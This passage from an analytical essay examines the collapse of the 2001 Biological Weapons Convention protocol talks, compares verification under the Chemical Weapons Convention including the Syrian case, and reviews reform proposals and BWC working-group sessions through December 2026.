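In July 1995 Russia asked for definitions of more than a dozen terms, among them "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". Ward recalls a Canadian delegate asking whether the Soviet Union had violated the BWC simply because it didn't know what the words meant. The proposal was dangerous in combination with Russia's thresholds, because a site that held less than the threshold would have been presumed compliant whatever its owner intended. That would have undone the general-purpose criterion.

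The Non-Aligned demands had a better basis in the treaty. Article III of the BWC forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Western governments met their Article III obligation through national export controls, which they coordinated in the Australia Group. Many developing countries regarded these controls as a breach of Article X.

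An alternative written mainly by Iran, India, Pakistan and China would have required an exporting country to grant a licence if the buyer's government promised peaceful use. A refused buyer could have appealed to a panel of experts, whose majority ruling would have been binding. Members would also have had to abolish existing export control groups. Ward objects that a government defending a refusal would have had to show the panel its secret intelligence and reveal its sources. Rissanen reports that Italy asked in May 2001 whether the plan's sponsors would themselves let an international body overturn a refusal they had made for reasons of national security.

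In 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement suggested cutting the number of random visits whenever requests for technical assistance visits exceeded the planned level, so enough requests would have eliminated random visits for that year. Zelicoff says that Article X took up as much negotiating time as the measures against proliferation. In *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (International Information Programs, 2001), Mahley called export controls a "lightning rod" for disagreement about what the talks were for.

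### Suspected violators at the table

The United States suspected that Russia, China and Iran, which were helping to write the protocol, had offensive biological programmes. Russia had inherited the largest of these from the Soviet Union, which had secretly built it up after joining the BWC. In 1979 anthrax broke out near a Soviet military biological site in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that offensive work had gone on there, but the Russian delegation to the protocol talks repeated the tainted meat story.

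Russia first proposed that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, should be able to order an investigation. It later suggested a long review procedure that would have excluded evidence from defectors, often the most useful kind. Russia also opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks, including any like the one at Sverdlovsk. China and Iran wanted restrictions too, although Ward concedes that their motives were less clear.

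The Soviet Union had been just as secretive about its chemical weapons, but by the last years of the CWC talks it had acknowledged its arsenal and was willing to destroy it. Russia never gave a comparable account of the biological programme. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a September 2001 editorial in the *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, drew the opposite conclusion to Ward's from this history. It asked how the United States expected to settle its questions about the former Soviet military sites at Ekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), Kirov and Sergiyev Posad without a protocol. Whether a protocol would have helped depends on whether Russia would have let investigators in, and its proposals in Geneva give little reason to think it would have.

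### American leadership

George H. W. Bush pressed for the CWC as vice-president and as president. Clinton endorsed the biological protocol in speeches but left the details to mid-level officials, who were virtually deadlocked for six years, according to Rosenberg. Ward describes two camps. One wanted to adapt the CWC's declarations, random inspections and large organisation. The other thought the analogy with the CWC was false and wanted only limited declarations, strong challenge investigations and a small staff. US policy started near the second position and had moved to a mixture of the two by 2000.

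Pearson and colleagues count more than 450 working papers, of which 16 were American, 44 British and 78 South African. Counting papers is a crude measure of leadership, but Ward and Zelicoff, who both opposed the text, also blame weak American leadership for the disorder.

The Americans won many of their demands. They obtained exemptions for smaller biodefence sites and a ban on sampling during visits. They also had the stated purpose of random visits changed from confirming that declarations were accurate to increasing confidence that those declarations were consistent. The allies gave way to keep the United States in the talks, which left the Western Group divided when it bargained with other countries. Because Tóth had already accommodated Washington, he had less room to accommodate others.

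The Senate was another obstacle. It had attached 28 conditions to its approval of the CWC in 1997, and Pearson and colleagues suggest that this made the administration reluctant to involve Congress in the protocol early. In Britain, by contrast, a parliamentary committee urged ministers to obtain the strongest system they could.

### Two compromise drafts

In 1992 the chairman of the chemical talks, the German ambassador Adolf von Wagner, replaced the disputed passages of the draft with his own compromises. Ward says this text made up most of the final treaty, and China and the more radical Non-Aligned states used the last stage to win further concessions from the West. Export controls were among the issues. In August 1992 Australia announced on behalf of the Australia Group that its members would review their chemical controls, with the aim of lifting them for states that complied with the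 CWC. This gave the critics a concession, though the exporters would still decide whether to lift the controls.

Tóth hoped for a similar ending. He told delegates in April 2001 that his text was meant to make "all delegations unhappy". About forty countries welcomed it during the session. On 2 May ten of them, including Austria, Brazil and South Africa, jointly called it the basis for concluding the talks.

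Two days later China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka issued a joint statement against this approach. They cited "wide differences" over definitions, declarations, clarification visits, the approval of investigations, export rules and the protocol's entry into force. They wanted to return immediately to the rolling text. As Rissanen points out, they didn't explain how working from a draft with some 1,400 brackets would settle these issues faster. India and Mexico didn't join the statement, but a few days later both joined a paper calling for multilateral export rules.

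Ward describes an impending "train wreck" and says the statement of 4 May defeated Tóth's attempt to force a conclusion. Rissanen, writing at the time, describes a less hostile session. By the last week the sceptics were discussing Tóth's proposals in informal meetings, and Iran was willing to work on them if the rolling text remained as a "safety net". Tóth found the session "surprisingly constructive" but admitted that positions on export controls were still very far apart. Rissanen's report deserves more weight on the mood of the session, since Ward had left the delegation two months earlier, but the disagreements Ward lists were real.

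The Americans hardly spoke. *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) says that by May the press was reporting that Washington was preparing to reject the text. Iran told the meeting that it could not make concessions and then "be surprised at the last stage".

### The American rejection

When the final session opened on 23 July, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported Tóth's text as the basis for a decision. On 25 July Mahley announced that the United States could not support it, "even with changes". In his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he objected to the whole approach as well as to particular clauses.

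Mahley mainly argued that the CWC was the wrong model. He said an undeclared chemical plant would stand out, but in biology the United States alone had thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and they changed constantly. The protocol would therefore send visitors to a random sample of an almost random selection of sites, most of them in countries unlikely to be making weapons. Even the most intrusive inspections the Americans could devise would not have produced complete and accurate information.

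He also said that the text put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk while allowing a violator to hide work in places it did not have to declare. Parts of the text did not meet American requirements for ratification. He attacked other delegations' demands to abolish export control groups. He told reporters afterwards that challenge investigations were not among the main American difficulties, although he doubted they would work within this protocol.

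Pearson and colleagues answered the speech almost line by line and called the decision a "huge mistake" based on illogical assessments. Their most convincing argument is that the US position was inconsistent. In 1994 the United States had itself proposed a binding system with short-notice on-site measures, and in 1998 it joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. It then complained about gaps in the declarations that it had helped to create. Tóth's text did not include the demand to abolish the Australia Group, and it required members to regulate their exports.

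The contrast with the CWC is also open to challenge, because Washington supported that treaty even though some types of site were rarely inspected under it. Assuming that states declared 2,500 biological sites, random visits would have reached about 3.6% of them a year. The OPCW planned to inspect 8% of Schedule 3 sites in 2000, but only 0.1% of the plants making unlisted organic chemicals.

Their case is weaker on whether the protocol would have caught or deterred anyone. They object that the mandate never mentioned uncovering illicit activity, but a government may reasonably want a protocol to do that before it accepts the burdens. They also predict that a state planning a weapons programme would probably stay out of the protocol. If so, Mahley was right that most visits would go to innocent countries, even if other states could have learned something from a refusal to join.

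The delegations spent the rest of the session on a report, but they could not agree on that either, because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States, even indirectly. Cuba and Iran were the harshest critics in the first days, according to *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001).

The BWC's members met again for a review conference on 19 November. The American under-secretary of state John Bolton named countries that he said were violating the treaty and offered alternatives to the protocol. *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC*, another *CBW Conventions Bulletin* editorial, described the alternatives as mostly old ideas for voluntary national measures. On 7 December, less than two hours before the scheduled close, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate. Annual meetings would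 replace it, with an expert group that "will not negotiate measures", as quoted in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002).

Only the United States wanted to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference suspended its work for a year. Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that a State Department official blamed the failure on disputes over non-compliance and technology transfers. Delegates did disagree on those issues, but they had already agreed on much of the final declaration when the American proposal arrived. Bolton said that the last day is when people negotiate. The mandate remained legally in force, but the group did not resume negotiations.

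### Was the protocol already doomed?

Ward argues that the talks would have failed even if the United States had not rejected the protocol. Every state had a veto, and Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan were demanding changes that would have ruined the protocol. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on grounds of national security. Iran said there would be no protocol until members resolved the question of transfers. In Ward's view, the 1994 mandate had forced the West to either accept a harmful treaty or walk away.

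Ward's own account of the CWC negotiations weakens the case for the word "unavoidable". Those talks also required consensus, and China and radical Non-Aligned states attacked the chairman's text there too, but they settled after winning concessions. Ward argues that the dissatisfaction in 2001 was unprecedented in "intensity and breadth". The breadth is doubtful, because seven states signed the statement of 4 May while about forty welcomed the text. He has a stronger case on intensity. Iran said it no longer trusted assurances made outside a treaty's text, because those it had received about the CWC, including promises of pressure on states that stayed out, had not been kept. A promise like Australia's in 1992 would therefore have been less persuasive in 2001.

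The support Tóth's text received in July doesn't prove that agreement was close either. States that accept a draft as a basis for decision can still insist on changing it, and one government could have blocked the result. But the hard-liners had little reason to reveal their final positions while the United States withheld its own. Mahley said at his press conference that some countries had wrongly expected Washington to compromise at the end, as negotiators usually do. The United States ruled out even an amended text, which ended the talks before Iran, China or Russia had to choose between dropping their demands and taking the blame for blocking a treaty.

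## The lessons analysts draw and how the record bears them out

The simplest lesson analysts draw from the two treaties is that a ban needs inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform agreements on AI, concludes that inspection powers have been vital to the OPCW and that the lack of them undermined the BWC. Dando and Whitby write that two decades have been lost because the BWC remains weak. Other analysts also want better checks on biological weapons but doubt that the CWC is the right model. The OPCW's 29 years of work provide some evidence on both points.

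### What the chemical inspectors achieved

By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical stockpile its members had declared, according to UN News' *Syria* (2025). Nobody checked whether the BWC's members had destroyed their biological weapons, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological programme instead. The record therefore supports the case for inspection where weapons are declared, although most of the owners of chemical weapons had already decided to give them up.

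Syria was a harder test. It joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack in the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people and the UN Security Council demanded the rapid destruction of its arsenal. The OPCW (2025) has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But since 2014 OPCW staff have been unable to confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete, and they feared it left out large quantities of agents and munitions (Global Issues, *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction*, 2026). Of the 26 issues they raised, 19 were still unresolved in June 2025 (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025).

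Chemical attacks also continued after Syria joined. In 2020 an OPCW investigation team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that government forces had carried out several of them in late March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote. They could do little more by themselves, and Russia's veto protected Syria in the Security Council.

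The hidden weapons were discovered only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new government promised to cooperate, and in May 2026 an OPCW team searched undeclared sites with its support. The team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) adds that the inspectors recovered documents. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to Eyon's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026). By September the OPCW had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014.

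The inspectors realised early on that Syria's declaration was unreliable, and they kept their questions open for more than a decade. But they couldn't make Assad's government answer, and the weapons stayed hidden until a new government wanted them found. An inspectorate can usefully refuse to endorse a false declaration, but it can't force a determined government to correct one.

In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, in the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the treaty's Article VI. Politics within the Council blocked any investigation (Cropper, Rath and colleagues, 2023, *A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention*). The UN Secretary-General can have experts investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not their alleged development or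 production. No standing body could therefore test Russia's accusation or clear the accused countries.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The CWC's strongest tool against hidden weapons is the challenge inspection. No member requested one in the treaty's first 24 years, and there is no public record of a request since. In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the CWC but never requested a challenge inspection there. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) opens with the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, and describes such a request as still "uncharted territory".

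Governments probably hold back for several reasons. Explaining a suspicion may expose a state's intelligence sources. If the host has emptied the building in time, a clean result will help the guilty party. In Syria, the war also made any visit dangerous.

The OPCW investigated the Syrian attacks through special missions instead. Revill and colleagues quote the disarmament specialist Ralf Trapp, who warned that such ad hoc arrangements leave OPCW staff defending their methods against governments with a strong interest in the case. Russia's reaction to the 2026 discoveries fits this description. Its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

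Tóth's text for the biological protocol required a majority vote before inspectors could enter a suspect laboratory, a much stricter rule than the CWC's. The dispute over this rule looks less important now, because no state has used even the CWC's easier procedure, so a looser rule in the protocol might have made little difference. The lack of challenge inspections also weakens Tucker's argument that they and random visits would reinforce each other, since a state that hid a plant would have had little reason to expect a challenge.

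Wasil and colleagues list the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections among the powers that have "played crucial roles" in making agreements effective. The record doesn't support this, because the OPCW has never used that authority. It may have deterred violations that nobody can count, but it did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons as a member. The OPCW's supervised destruction and routine inspections are much better evidence for their general point. They also mistakenly attribute the BWC protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 to VEREX, which had finished its work in 1993.

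For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest on-site and challenge inspections, continuous monitoring, and hardware that alerts an international authority to unauthorised code. They recognise that enforcement may depend on the Security Council, which deadlocked over Syria. The two weapons treaties also raise the question of whether inspectors would have anything to count. Large data centres are visible and could be declared, much like chemical plants, but a trained model's weights are a file that people can copy, which makes them closer to microbes in that respect. The OPCW's experience also suggests that designers of an AI agreement should rely mainly on routine inspections, because governments may be unwilling to accuse another state by demanding a challenge inspection.

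### Copying the CWC's core

Dando and Whitby think an effective BWC will need to consider declarations, visits and inspections like those in the CWC. They don't expect rapid progress, so this is advice for when politics allows it. Their argument that both treaties share the task of preventing weapons from returning has grown stronger now that the declared chemical stockpiles are gone. The treaties also overlap on bioregulators, substances that control processes in the body, as well as on toxins. The OPCW's future work will therefore look more like a biological inspectorate's than its early work did.

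The case for copying the CWC is strongest for declarations. John Gee, a deputy head of the OPCW whom Dando and Whitby quote, said that the first CWC declarations answered many questions that governments could previously assess only through press reports and intelligence estimates. The BWC relies on annual reports known as confidence-building measures, which members are not legally required to submit. According to Cropper and colleagues, 2022 was the first year in which more than half of the members submitted one. Compulsory declarations would probably raise that share considerably.

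Even a false declaration can help inspectors, as Syria's did, because it commits a government to an account that they can test. Testing such an account would be harder in biology, where there are fewer quantities to reconcile. The evidence for routine visits and challenge inspections is thinner, because no treaty organisation has yet carried out routine biological visits and the CWC's members have never used challenge inspections.

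In 2010, Donald Mahley, who had announced the American rejection in 2001, called the CWC an "albatross" for the protocol talks because many committed Western delegations had treated it as their model. He also admitted that the protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders, and that government agencies had found fault with other countries' proposals without doing the work needed to develop alternatives. The failure of 2001 is therefore weak evidence that no workable system exists, since the government with the strongest objections never seriously looked for one.

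Dando and Whitby also note that some states that appeared to be stalling in the 1990s later became enthusiastic supporters of verification. They may have changed their minds. But those states risked little by calling for verification while they could count on the United States to oppose it, so their statements don't show how much access they would give inspectors.

### Starting with smaller steps

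Revill and colleagues doubt that members should try to revive anything like the protocol. They would start with a new version of VEREX, open to all members and drawing on scientists, industry and international organisations. The original group asked how to tell whether a state was developing or holding biological weapons. The new one could also consider individual laboratories and groups, suspicious outbreaks, and ways to trace an agent to its source. It could discuss how much evidence anyone should need before using a particular measure.

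They also want clearer procedures for consultations between members and for complaints to the Security Council, because good instruments are of little use unless members have agreed when to use them. States could begin with a political promise to accept an investigation if another member accused them. The CWC's experience supports this only in part. Agreed rules might have spared the OPCW some of the arguments over its special missions in Syria, but the treaty already had detailed rules for challenge inspections and its members didn't use them. New procedures also wouldn't remove the veto that a permanent Council member could use to protect itself.

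Finally, they propose a stronger institution, with more staff, regular reviews of new science, and possibly a body to examine obstacles to peaceful cooperation. They consider this body politically necessary because the long-running dispute over access to biotechnology continues.

Cropper and colleagues would divide the work into modules that members could adopt separately and expand as confidence grew. Their first priority is an international body to analyse members' annual reports and raise possible violations, such as the one Kazakhstan proposed in 2021. Its staff could use software to search large amounts of text and compare the reports with scientific publications and other public information. The BWC's small support unit now has no mandate to do this.

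A second module would make the reports compulsory one form at a time, beginning with the form on national laws. Poorer states would get money and expertise to complete it, so a refusal to report would be harder to explain innocently. The third would make formal consultations less confrontational. A neutral chairperson or a rotating group of states would screen each accusation and either dismiss it or send it to a meeting of all members.

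These modules would be cheap, and they fit the technical limits of biological inspection better than a system based on counting. But they would do little about the hardest cases. A government with a secret weapons programme can still pass excellent laws, and public information is more likely to reveal an omission by an open university than a hidden military laboratory. Some states object that small successes reduce the pressure for a binding treaty. There has been little evidence of this since 2001, because members have made only modest changes and a binding treaty is still no closer.

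### The talks since 2022

In December 2022 the BWC's review conference set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. Its remit included compliance, verification and possible legally binding measures, which members had largely avoided for two decades. Dando and Whitby credit a change in the American position. US under-secretary of state Bonnie Jenkins had said at the conference that members needed to explore what might work, "including possible verification measures". The conference also enlarged the support unit from three people to four.

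More surprisingly, President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He didn't explain what the system would check or where its data would come from, and his government published no plan.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised diplomats to worry less about the technical details. He didn't think AI could solve the verification problem, but he saw Trump's speech as a rare sign of high-level American interest. Russia had also called the idea "brilliant". He suggested offering Trump projects that fit his wish to export American technology, such as AI tools to help poorer countries with biomedical research and their annual reports. He warned that the opportunity was already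 fading because nothing had followed the speech.

The working group met from 8 to 12 December 2025, and its chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, hoped to finish its report that week. The draft proposed a new group on compliance and verification, open to all members, to develop measures that would detect and deter violations and could be legally binding. The delegates failed to agree on the report and scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026. The annual meeting of BWC members was scheduled for three days the following week but lasted only one because Russia blocked the agenda.

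On 15 December, US officials held an event about Trump's initiative. Thomas DiNanno, the under-secretary for arms control, said that AI could strengthen the BWC's implementation and "possibly support eventual verification measures". His examples included help with annual reports, monitoring of supply chains, earlier detection of biological incidents and better screening of DNA orders. He returned to verification at the end and called for "new thinking", but didn't mention AI.

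Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, was unimpressed. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, he writes that the speakers hardly discussed verification and sidestepped questions about how anyone would establish that an AI system worked, and that the United States submitted no working paper on the idea. Events so far fit his reading better than Fluegel's, though Fluegel had made his hopes conditional on quick action. Russia praised the speech but was no more cooperative in Geneva afterwards. Software can't give inspectors access to a closed laboratory, but the applications DiNanno listed could still be useful, particularly for the kind of analysis that Cropper and colleagues propose.

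The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the working group made some progress in August 2026. Smaller groups of delegates moved closer to agreement on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, including how often it would report. They remained deeply divided over transfer controls, which had also taken up much of the protocol negotiations.

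| Source | First step it recommends | Position when the final session opened |
|---|---|---|
| Dando and Whitby | Consider CWC-style declarations, visits and inspections when politics allows | No negotiations on such a system |
| Revill and colleagues | A new VEREX | A similar group proposed in the 2025 draft, but not yet agreed |
| Cropper and colleagues | A body to analyse members' reports | Not established |

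The August session somewhat supports the incremental approach, since delegates came closest to agreement on a modest proposal that threatened nobody's secrets. But every proposal needs consensus, so a state can hold up a small reform to win concessions on a larger issue. Combining reforms in a package, as Revill and colleagues recommend, gives each side a reason to compromise, but it also lets the dispute over exports delay the other reforms.

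The working group's final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to complete a report for the 2027 review conference. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the BWC still had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Delegates had not yet agreed on their recommendations.
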